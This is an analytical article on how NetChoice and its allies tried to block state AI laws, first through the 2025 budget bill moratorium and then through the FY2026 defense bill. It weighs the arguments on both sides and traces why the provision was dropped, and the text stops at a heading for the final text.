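# NetChoice and the attempt to block state AI laws through the FY2026 defense bill

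## NetChoice and the failed moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In 2025 Republicans in the United States Congress tried twice to block state laws on artificial intelligence. They first put a ban on enforcing them in that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate removed it in July. NetChoice openly supported this first attempt. It is a Washington trade association of internet companies that wants one set of national AI rules instead of separate rules in each state. In November and December party leaders and the White House tried to attach a similar provision to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. That also failed, and President Donald Trump turned to an executive order while his allies in Congress worked on separate bills.

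### The association

NetChoice was founded in 2001. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the opening filing in a suit against Nebraska's attorney general, lists YouTube, TikTok, Meta, Reddit, Snap and Nextdoor among its members. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax* adds Google and Amazon. So several members build their own AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a member by January 2026, but that was half a year after the budget fight ended, so its membership is weak evidence of whose interests NetChoice represented in the spring of 2025.

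Three people spoke for NetChoice on AI during the moratorium fight: Patrick Hedger, its director of policy; Amy Bos, then director of state and federal affairs; and Zach Lilly, then the deputy director. NetChoice's *About Us* page now lists Bos as vice president of government affairs and Lilly as director of government affairs.

NetChoice spends little on direct federal lobbying. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis of disclosure filings by the political reform group Issue One, puts its spending at $60,000 for April to June 2026. TechNet, another technology trade association, spent $440,000 that quarter, and Meta spent nearly $6 million. NetChoice took in about $22.6 million in 2024, so a year of federal lobbying at that rate would cost roughly 1% of its income.

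Much more of its visible work happens in the states. By mid-2025 NetChoice counted 530 testimonies across the country, 17 lawsuits in progress and two Supreme Court victories. Its general counsel testified on AI to a Wisconsin legislative study committee in October 2024. In March 2026 NetChoice (2026) opposed a Connecticut AI bill, asking legislators to keep the educational provisions and drop the mandates. In New York it lobbied against a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols against catastrophic misuse. That effort failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025), and the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That same month, NetChoice was asking the US Senate to halt state AI regulation altogether.

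NetChoice also challenges state laws in court. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) announced a suit over a law that requires websites to display warnings written by the state. By then the association's website listed cases against 18 states and the city of Chicago. Most of the suits concern social media, especially age checks and parental consent, and most rest on the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government called the results mixed.

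In the Chicago case, NetChoice argues instead that the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act preempts the city's tax on social media companies. When federal law preempts a state or local law on the same subject, it overrides that law. A trade association that fights state laws one at a time has an interest in preemption because a single act of Congress can block laws that would otherwise take dozens of suits to challenge.

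### What would have happened to Colorado's AI Act

Congress can displace state AI laws in several ways, and successive versions of the budget bill used more than one of them over eight weeks. A moratorium bans states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules to replace them. A funding condition is less direct because it lets states enforce their AI laws but withholds federal money from those that do. A federal standard replaces state AI rules with national ones.

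Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, is a good test case. It covers AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, and it requires the companies that build or use them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. As of summer 2025, its duties were due to begin in February 2026, but legislators later postponed them.

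The House's version would have left the Act on Colorado's books but barred the state from enforcing it until 2035. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the final House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The House exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, but the Act's penalties are civil. No federal duty would have replaced the Act. Colorado could still have sued over an AI product under its ordinary consumer protection law, since Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the ban, said states would remain free to use laws that did not target AI specifically.

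The Senate's version would have let Colorado either enforce the Act and forgo federal money, or take the money and leave the Act unenforced for ten years. The amount of money at stake was disputed. The Texas Tribune reported that the condition applied on its face to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that a loophole exposed all $42 billion of BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband in places that lack it. A state attached to its AI law might have given up money from the new fund, but if Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse, and the condition would have worked much like the House's ban.

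Unlike the moratorium, a federal standard would have permanently displaced Colorado's Act, but it would also have given Coloradans federal rules in its place. Whether they were better off would have depended on what Congress wrote. Neither chamber's version of the budget bill included such a standard, partly because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority so long as its provisions directly affect the budget. A national code of conduct for AI companies would have needed the usual 60 votes.

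### From the House committee to the Senate floor

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its text, which included the ten-year moratorium. NetChoice applauded it the next day. Hedger praised the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and also asked the same Congress to pass AI legislation along the lines of a report by the previous Congress's House task force on AI. From the start, the association was asking for a federal law to follow the ban on state enforcement.

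NetChoice repeated both points in *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* on 21 May, the morning of a House hearing on AI regulation. In it, Lilly commended the committee's leadership, and the association said it looked forward to working with lawmakers on "a federal package". At the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case for a "time out". The House passed the budget bill the next day by 215 votes to 214. The Rules Committee had already rejected an attempt by Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the moratorium.

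The Senate's budget rules made the House wording hard to keep, since a ban on state regulation neither spends nor saves money. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as the funding condition. Over a weekend in June, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit those rules, found that it complied. In NetChoice's statement on the ruling, Bos called on senators "to keep this big, beautiful provision". NetChoice also wrote to the Senate urging support for the measure, saying it would give the federal government time to develop a national approach. By then NetChoice had softened its language, calling the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a "10-year moratorium", as it had in May, though the length had not changed.

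NetChoice was one of many supporters of the moratorium, and probably not the most vocal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the moratorium as a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. It reported that companies mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, and gave the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS as examples. NetChoice is one of 41 entries in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, alongside Google, Meta, TechNet and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. The list is undated and does not name the measure, but the names fit the moratorium closely.

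On 25 June Cruz published a revised text that would have let states keep passing "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection statutes, even if they affected AI. Colorado's Act would not have qualified because it specifically targets AI. The revision did not settle the dispute over broadband money, and by then the provision faced opposition from other Republicans.

### Why the opposition grew

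The opponents shared a concern about the gap the ban would leave. Congress had passed very little AI law, so halting state enforcement would leave most uses of AI with no specific rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had made this point in May, before the Senate had the bill, saying that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed something "federally preemptive". Her state had recently passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses from AI imitation, and Nashville's music industry wanted to keep it.

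Other Republicans also wanted to protect state laws. Texas had just enacted a broad AI statute, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" that would block enforcement of protections against AI-generated child abuse imagery. John Cornyn, the state's other US senator, was also uneasy. Conservatives with no particular AI law in mind, including the Heritage Foundation, objected on grounds of states' rights. The funding condition had solved Cruz's procedural problem, but it gave his opponents another argument because it made states choose between rural broadband money and consumer protection.

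Critics on the left and in civil society raised concerns about deepfakes, children, jobs and discrimination. PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations* reported that the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice had signed the coalition's letter, so some employees of NetChoice's members were campaigning against its position. By the end, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, according to the committee Democrats' account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

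Cruz had little room for Republican defections. Republicans held 53 seats, and most of the 47 Democrats were ready to strike the provision. If all 47 voted to strike it, they would need only four Republicans to join them. The Texas Tribune named four ardent Republican opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. That probably explains why Cruz sought a deal with Blackburn.

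Senators Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise on 29 June. According to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, it cut the moratorium from ten years to five, exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, and kept the link to broadband funding. The exceptions appeared to protect the ELVIS Act, but an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that this condition undid the exceptions, in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. A law written to deal with AI burdens it on purpose, so a company that disliked the ELVIS Act could have argued in court that the exception did not cover it. Judges might have read "disproportionate"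 more narrowly than the coalition feared, but states would have had to litigate to find out, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the lawsuits could produce a patchwork of their own.

Blackburn dropped the deal in less than 24 hours, and by the end of 30 June she had joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision. Explaining her decision in a floor speech on the morning of 1 July, she listed the bills on privacy and AI imitation that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 that morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

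The 99 votes to strike the provision make the idea look more isolated than it was. Cruz himself voted to strike it after the deal that might have saved it collapsed, and Republican senators who had been content to pass it a few days earlier had no reason to go on record for something that was going to fail. A fairer measure of the opposition is the handful of Republicans who were against the provision before the deal collapsed, which was enough to defeat it. None of NetChoice's three press statements on the budget bill addresses the five-year version, so it is unclear whether the group would have accepted the exceptions.

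Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without any limit on state AI laws. Few people on either side thought the question was settled. Cantwell said the vote left room to write a national framework, while TechNet had argued that pausing state regulation would better support that work. A week before the vote, Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, had told Bloomberg that any serious AI legislation from then on would probably include some version of the provision.

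## NetChoice and its allies in the campaign for the defense bill

After July, supporters of preemption needed another bill to carry it. By November 2025, only the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) looked certain to become law before the new year, according to the *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2025), a newsletter from i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies. Members of Congress often add measures to the NDAA that have nothing to do with defense.

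The NDAA also had advantages over the budget bill. The budget rules that had forced Senator Ted Cruz to rewrite the moratorium do not apply to a defense bill, so Republicans could write an outright ban or a full set of national AI rules. House and Senate negotiators also settle the final text of the NDAA. If they included preemption, a senator who disliked it would probably have to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it. In July, opponents had needed only a majority to pass an amendment.

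However, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. With 53 seats, Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside their party, and more if any of their own members refused to support the bill. Party leaders also dislike additions that reduce support for the defense bill. Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, called adding preemption "a really big lift", because leaders would need some of the same members who had just helped to remove it from the budget bill.

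### From Scalise's remark to Trump's post

The campaign became public over two days, starting on Monday 17 November, when Punchbowl asked Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, about technology policies in the NDAA. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said. Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes preemption, reprinted the interview in *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025). Cruz had repeatedly said he wanted a second attempt, but House Republican leaders had kept quiet about one until Scalise's interview.

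The next evening President Trump called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China would otherwise catch up. StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* quotes his instruction to Congress: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He also said a common framework could be one that "protects children AND prevents censorship", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump bemoans 'woke AI' in urging 'one federal standard' for technology* (2025). A moratorium alone would not have supplied the national rules he asked for.

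White House officials had already spent several weeks pressing members of Congress, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named Scalise and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as the leaders of the drive, joined by technology lobbyists. Their main targets were new rules in New York and California. They had little time, because congressional leaders hoped to settle the defense bill before Thanksgiving on 27 November. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported that a draft executive order against state AI laws was circulating at the same time, which gave the White House another option.

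### What NetChoice did

NetChoice does not appear to have publicly urged Congress to put preemption in the defense bill. No press release, quotation or joint letter in which it did so has been found. In June, by contrast, it publicly appealed to the Senate to keep the moratorium in the budget bill.

Some of NetChoice's members took part in the wider campaign. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) names Meta and Google among the companies that had argued for preemption, but it does not name NetChoice. Lobbying by members is separate from lobbying by the association. NetChoice notes in its submissions to the government that its views are not necessarily those of its members, and the same must be true in reverse.

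NetChoice did comment on the bill once. The day after Congress released the final text in December, it praised a provision that provides funding through 2028 for the PROTECT Our Children Act, a 2008 law on investigating online predators. Amy Bos said that the association had been advocating for the money. The press release did not mention AI. By then leaders had dropped preemption, so the omission is weak evidence of what NetChoice wanted in November. But the association was evidently following the bill and willing to talk about it.

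Lobbying disclosures can be too vague to show whether a group lobbied privately on a particular bill. NetChoice's outside lobbying firm, S-3 Group (2026), filed a report for April to June 2026 that listed artificial intelligence last among technology issues and did not name an AI bill. A report that vague for the last quarter of 2025 would not show whether anyone had lobbied on the NDAA. One of the four lobbyists on the account, Matt Bravo, had been Scalise's director of floor operations when Scalise was majority whip. That gave NetChoice a link to the House leader of the campaign, at least by 2026, but there is no evidence that Bravo used it to help the campaign.

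NetChoice also left the defense bill out of its later account of its own record. In a July 2026 comment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, NetChoice (2026) recalled praising Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and his executive order that December, but mentioned nothing it did in between. Lobbyists seldom publicize their defeats, so this omission is only weak evidence that NetChoice stayed out of the campaign for the bill.

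One plausible reason for the silence is that NetChoice had no public text to endorse. Nobody published the November drafts, unlike the language it had praised in May and June. NetChoice may also have left the lobbying to members with far larger budgets for it. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts 2025 federal lobbying spending at $26.29 million for Meta and $16.62 million for Alphabet, Google's parent company, though those totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on.

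### The case NetChoice made in October

Three weeks before Scalise spoke, NetChoice told the White House why it wanted preemption. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public which federal rules were holding back AI, and Hedger (2025) replied for the association on 27 October in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*. Most of his 14 pages concern federal policy, such as antitrust cases, merger paperwork and export controls on chips, but he also criticized state laws.

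Hedger argued in different places that state AI laws conflict, that small firms suffer most from the cost of complying, that foreign rivals gain, and that existing law already covers many of the harms. Together, these points form Hedger's case for Congress to replace the patchwork with a "consistent, light-touch national framework".

The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), which opposed preemption, counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted that year. The number of laws does not mean that they conflict. They cover subjects as different as child safety, algorithmic bias and the workforce, and a company can obey a deepfake law in one state and a hiring law in another. Hedger gave no example of two AI laws that a company could not obey at once.

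By July 2026 NetChoice had made this claim more specific. It argued in a comment to the FTC that state attorneys general with opposing politics could enforce vague standards in opposite directions, so that complying in one state would create liability in another. That is possible, but the same comment asked the FTC to identify conflicting state mandates for Congress, which suggests that NetChoice still lacked a good list of them. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that even compatible laws force a company to pay people to track 50 legislatures.

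Such costs are probably harder on a startup, which has less revenue to cover them, but Hedger's evidence for this is thin. When he wrote that differing state rules are "particularly difficult on startups and small firms", he was discussing data privacy laws. His figures on AI come from Europe, where startups reported that 45% of their technology costs were related to compliance and nearly two-thirds were delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. The source is a report by Strand Partners and Amazon Web Services, and Amazon is a NetChoice member. The figures also don't support his argument against a patchwork of state laws, because the European Union's AI Act is a single law for the whole bloc and any burden it puts on startups would have another cause.

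TechNet's *The Need for a National AI Standard* argues directly that AI laws hurt small firms, citing the US Chamber of Commerce, another supporter of preemption. But the rules the campaign most wanted to stop were aimed at big companies. California's new law requires large AI developers to disclose their security protocols, and New York's bill covered developers of the most advanced models. Colorado's AI Act better supports Hedger's argument, since it also applies to ordinary businesses that use AI to hire people or approve loans.

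Hedger wrote that a patchwork of state laws "hands a significant advantage to our global rivals". He cited assessments that China is closing the gap in AI, but none that attributes this to state laws, and he also blamed federal antitrust and merger policy for slowing American companies. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) argued against preemption in a letter to congressional leaders on 21 November, noting that California regulates technology and is still home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This is good evidence that state regulation has not driven the industry away, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the effect of AI laws, because many of those companies were in California before it had any.

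Hedger had better support for his claim that much existing law already applies to AI. An employer who uses software to discriminate, for example, is still discriminating. He listed the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, along with state consumer protection and civil rights laws. California's attorney general agreed at least in part, having issued a legal advisory on how the state's existing laws apply to AI.

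Still, those laws mostly work after someone has been harmed and can prove it. Colorado's Act requires companies to take care beforehand, and civil rights law has no equivalent of the safety protocols in New York's bill. Hedger's point is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about the patchwork. State consumer protection laws differ too, and if companies can comply with 50 of those, he needed to explain why 50 AI laws would be so much worse.

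Even if Hedger was right on every point, his argument supports a federal law more than a ban on state enforcement that puts no federal rules in place. He asked for a national framework but did not say what it should require of AI companies, and he pointed to no draft bill. He was much more specific about data privacy, for which NetChoice had already drafted a model bill that would require companies to report data breaches, let people request deletion of their data, and override state privacy laws.

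### A fallback that did not need Congress

Hedger also suggested that, "in the absence of a moratorium", the government revise the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several states had built the framework into their own rules. Colorado's Act requires businesses that use high-risk AI systems to have a risk management program that takes the framework into account, and it gives organizations that comply with the framework a defense against enforcement. California drew on the framework for guidelines on how state agencies buy and use generative AI.

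If NIST rewrites the guide, it can change how some state laws work in practice without a vote in Congress or any state legislature. The AI Action Plan had already directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. A Colorado company that followed a shorter framework might still be able to claim the defense. Hedger thought this would give companies more consistency until Congress adopted "a full federal framework".

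The method does not affect state laws that do not mention the framework, and a legislature that disliked the new version could stop referring to it. One of Hedger's examples was out of date. He quoted a law firm's September 2024 article on a California bill that would have required developers of advanced models to consider NIST guidance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

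### What the allies wanted in place of state laws

The campaign's supporters agreed on overriding state laws but not on what should replace them. *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, a commentary in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, describes Scalise and Cruz as pushing for preemption without a meaningful federal standard. It adds that they were probably open to negotiation and had begun with a bad offer. Sacks's position is less clear. Insurance Journal credits him with leading the late push to add the language, but the proposals then circulating ranged from only halting state regulation to versions that included some federal rules.

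Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state laws. It is unclear how hard each of them lobbied for the defense bill, and a company can sincerely want national rules and also welcome a pause on state laws until they arrive. Among trade associations, TechNet campaigned for a national standard, and in December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) called on Congress to pass a permanent federal framework. That statement was about Trump's executive order, however, and came after the defense bill campaign had failed. NetChoice's October comment took a similar position, but it treated a moratorium as a useful first step.

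Nathan Leamer changed his position the most during the campaign. He ran an advocacy organization with money from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Transformer, Leamer visited the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption. The timing suggests some influence, but Sacks, who worked there, already supported preemption. Near the end of the campaign, Leamer endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's view, the industry would have considered far too broad six months earlier.

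Nobody published the drafts, so they are known only from press reports, and reporters sometimes used "moratorium" and "federal standard" for the same proposal. Punchbowl described language that would "effectively ban state regulation" of AI. Insurance Journal reported that some versions would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal ones. In November it had described another approach, in which AI companies could avoid state regulation by agreeing to federal standards in other areas, such as child safety.

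Under that voluntary version, a company might have accepted federal rules on child safety and, in return, been exempted from Colorado's unrelated rules on hiring and lending. The reports don't make clear whether the drafts would have allowed this.

Republicans needed Democratic votes, which gave them a practical reason to move toward federal rules. Moderate Democrats and members from California had told Punchbowl that they were interested in a federal AI law that preempted the states but would not accept a blanket pause without a federal standard first. Several conservative Republicans took the same view. On 2 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still looking for a version that "preserves states' rights", and that both sides were "kind of dug in".

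## The opponents and the removal of the provision

Many of the people who had defeated the summer moratorium also opposed its successor. StateScoop reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, responded to Scalise's interview the same day, calling the idea "a poison pill" and adding "we will block it". By 26 November, state officials, campaign groups and House Democrats had sent Congress at least six letters against it. The provision had not been published, so the signers had to guess what it contained, and most assumed it was about as broad as the summer ban.

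### State officials

State legislators sent the letter with the most elected officials behind it. On Monday 24 November, lawmakers from 43 states asked Congress to keep preemption out of the defense bill. Reported counts of the signers rose from over 270 in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* to more than 280 in MeriTalk, and finally to over 290 in MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The press release also lists 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. That adds up to only 280, so the breakdown probably predates the last signatures, but more than a third of the signers were Republicans. The legislators wrote that constituents bring them complaints about AI scams and risks to children online, and that states may be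 able to respond faster than Congress.

The next day 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Forty had signed a similar letter in May. The 36 included the attorney general of Louisiana, the home state of Scalise and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. Colorado's attorney general, who would enforce that state's AI Act, did not sign.

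The attorneys general were especially worried about chatbots that hold inappropriate conversations with children. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* (2025) explained that they also wanted "narrowly tailored" AI laws to complement the older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. NAAG's examples include state laws that protect renters from rents set by algorithm. A law against deception does not obviously reach a landlord who uses pricing software openly. At least some of the new laws therefore add protections that the older ones lack, even if existing law already covers many of the harms, as NetChoice's Patrick Hedger claims.

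California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the joint letter and had already sent his own on 21 November (California Attorney General, 2025). He urged congressional leaders to keep the NDAA on national defense, and said that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. Companies could then still face 50 different sets of rules, which is what the industry wanted to end. Bonta would presumably have objected even to a strict federal standard if it overrode California's laws.

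State technology officers put more weight on timing. Writing for the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2025) on 26 November, Doug Robinson warned against preempting the states "before a federal framework is even in place". His main example was that 45 states have made AI-generated child sexual abuse material a crime. This is not a strong example, because the House's summer moratorium exempted laws with criminal penalties, and a similar exemption in the defense bill would have saved those laws. Robinson could not have known whether the new drafts had one. The National League of Cities (NLC, 2025) also objected, saying on 19 November that local leaders should decide how far to embrace AI and the data centers that support it.

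Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, came out against the plan on 18 November, the day Trump endorsed it. He called it "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would stop states from acting on censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, intellectual property violations, and data centers' use of power and water. His underlying objection was about self-government, so a federal standard would not have resolved it. On 4 December he proposed a state "AI Bill of Rights" that would ban AI therapy and give parents more oversight of their children's chatbot use, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states*.

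Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, also opposed the measure, according to The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

### Safety groups and civil society

ARI campaigns for safeguards on AI and had helped organize the opposition in the summer. Its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, called the new attempt "the worst kind of backroom politics" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. He objected to the haste and secrecy, and to the risk that a quickly written ban might override state laws such as those that protect artists from deepfakes and support workers facing automation.

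The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress brought together the broadest coalition for a letter of 19 November. The letter had more than 250 signatories, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). They included unions, parents' groups, artists, environmentalists and two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice signed, as they had in the summer. Issue One, the source of several of the lobbying figures above, also signed.

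In their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the groups went too far in claiming that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". States could still have used their ordinary consumer protection laws under the summer versions, and nobody had shown that the November drafts were harsher.

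The groups had a better argument, which was that without transparency, regulators would often find those ordinary laws "virtually impossible" to enforce. Suppose a woman suspects that hiring software rejected her because of her race. Discrimination is already illegal, but to prove it she needs to know something about how the software made its decision, and some state AI laws require companies to disclose such information. If the groups were right, the existing laws on Hedger's list give less protection than they appear to.

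A whistleblower coalition made a related argument in a letter on 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Ten organizations and seven individuals signed it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report a violation of another law. If Congress blocks state AI laws, employees at AI companies have fewer violations to report and therefore less protection.

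The effect of this would depend on how many state laws Congress blocked. The coalition's most concrete example was SB 53, the California law on large AI developers. It protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks even when their employer has broken no law, and Congress had passed nothing equivalent. The coalition supported a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but refused in advance to accept it in exchange for preemption. Since the letter went out on the day Scalise gave up, it probably had little influence on his decision.

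Some groups would have objected to the provision in any bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said its concerns would be the same whether the provision appeared in the NDAA, a standalone bill or an executive order. Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* also objected to using the defense bill, which it called "wholly distinct from tech regulation".

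### The industry's reply about the gap

Opponents most often objected, as Senator Marsha Blackburn had in May, that state protections would disappear before federal ones existed. The industry replied that it wanted federal rules too. NetChoice had told senators in June that a pause would give the federal government time to write them, and Hedger's point about existing law implied that people would still have some protection in the meantime.

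A pause on state laws would not oblige Congress to pass a federal one, though. In a letter of 26 November from the Office of Representative Matsui (2025), 81 House Democrats wrote that the federal government had yet to "enact, or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. Companies also have less reason to help pass a federal law once state laws are blocked. The whistleblower coalition went further and said that the companies demanding preemption had "consistently opposed federal legislation". That claim is too strong for NetChoice, at least, given its model privacy bill.

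Putting the federal rules in the same bill would have been the more convincing reply. According to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025), one of the proposals circulating on 20 November copied language from California's new law. Companies might have accepted that. The House Democrats quoted OpenAI as pleased that the law offered a path to "harmonization with the federal government", and Meta as calling it a positive step. A national version would have closed much of the regulatory gap for the largest developers. But it would not have helped a job applicant in Colorado, because the California law covers transparency and safety at large AI companies, not discrimination by employers who use their products.

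The industry also repeated its warning about Chinese competitors, but how much state rules slow American companies depends partly on how many of those rules apply to AI developers. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* cites a study that found 69% of the AI laws states adopted in 2025 put no requirements on developers. By that measure, the count of 100 laws overstates how much states regulate developers. The companies could fairly answer that their main complaint was about California and New York, whose rules do apply to developers.

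Both sides claimed public support. The House Democrats cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that the public opposes having no rules, but it does not show whether people want Congress or the states to write them, since someone who favored a strict federal standard could easily be among the 80%.

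### Resistance in Congress

The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 of the 47 Democrats could block it to stop the provision. On 20 November, Markey and Warren (2025), the two Democratic senators from Massachusetts, asked their colleagues to oppose any version of the NDAA that contained the moratorium. "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law," they wrote. In the House, the Congressional Progressive Caucus formally opposed the provision after a supermajority of its members voted to do so.

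Republican leaders never tested this threat, and it might not have held, because many senators dislike voting against a defense bill. But Democrats also had people inside the negotiations. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would "absolutely" try to keep the moratorium out, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). He thought states had to take the lead because Congress had not produced suitable legislation. Someone familiar with the talks told Semafor that the issue was a "red line" for Democrats. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the committee, declined to comment.

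Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told Politico, "I'm going to be opposed to that," as quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. He objected on procedural grounds, saying that by custom, negotiators add outside measures to the NDAA only when the "four corners" of the committees responsible for the subject agree. The four corners are the chairman and the senior member of the other party in each chamber. In the Senate, the responsible committee was Commerce, so the custom came close to giving a veto to its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, who had led the fight against the moratorium in the summer.

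Rogers did not say that he feared losing votes for the defense bill, but that concern is clearer in accounts of the party leadership. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the dispute sink the bill. The custom Rogers described also helps protect support for the bill, since a measure that all four corners support is unlikely to cost many votes.

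Some Republicans opposed preemption itself. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said states must keep the right to make their own AI laws. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told the program *Washington Watch* that the provision would stop states from fighting deepfake pornography and protecting children online, The Washington Stand reported. He conceded that "there's some crazy regulation out there" in some states, but said this was what federalism was for. He added that most of the child protection laws came from Republican states. His argument was awkward for colleagues who had presented preemption mainly as a defense against California and New York.

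On 2 December Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Insurance Journal. He said the NDAA is a bill "you have to build a separate coalition on". Hawley posted that the provision was terrible "and should remain OUT". According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, credited the coalition of parents, workers, faith leaders and state lawmakers. The letters probably helped to keep Democrats united and made it easier for Republicans to object. But the provision was already in serious trouble when the legislators and attorneys general wrote, because Rogers had announced his opposition and Reed was also against it.

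### The final text

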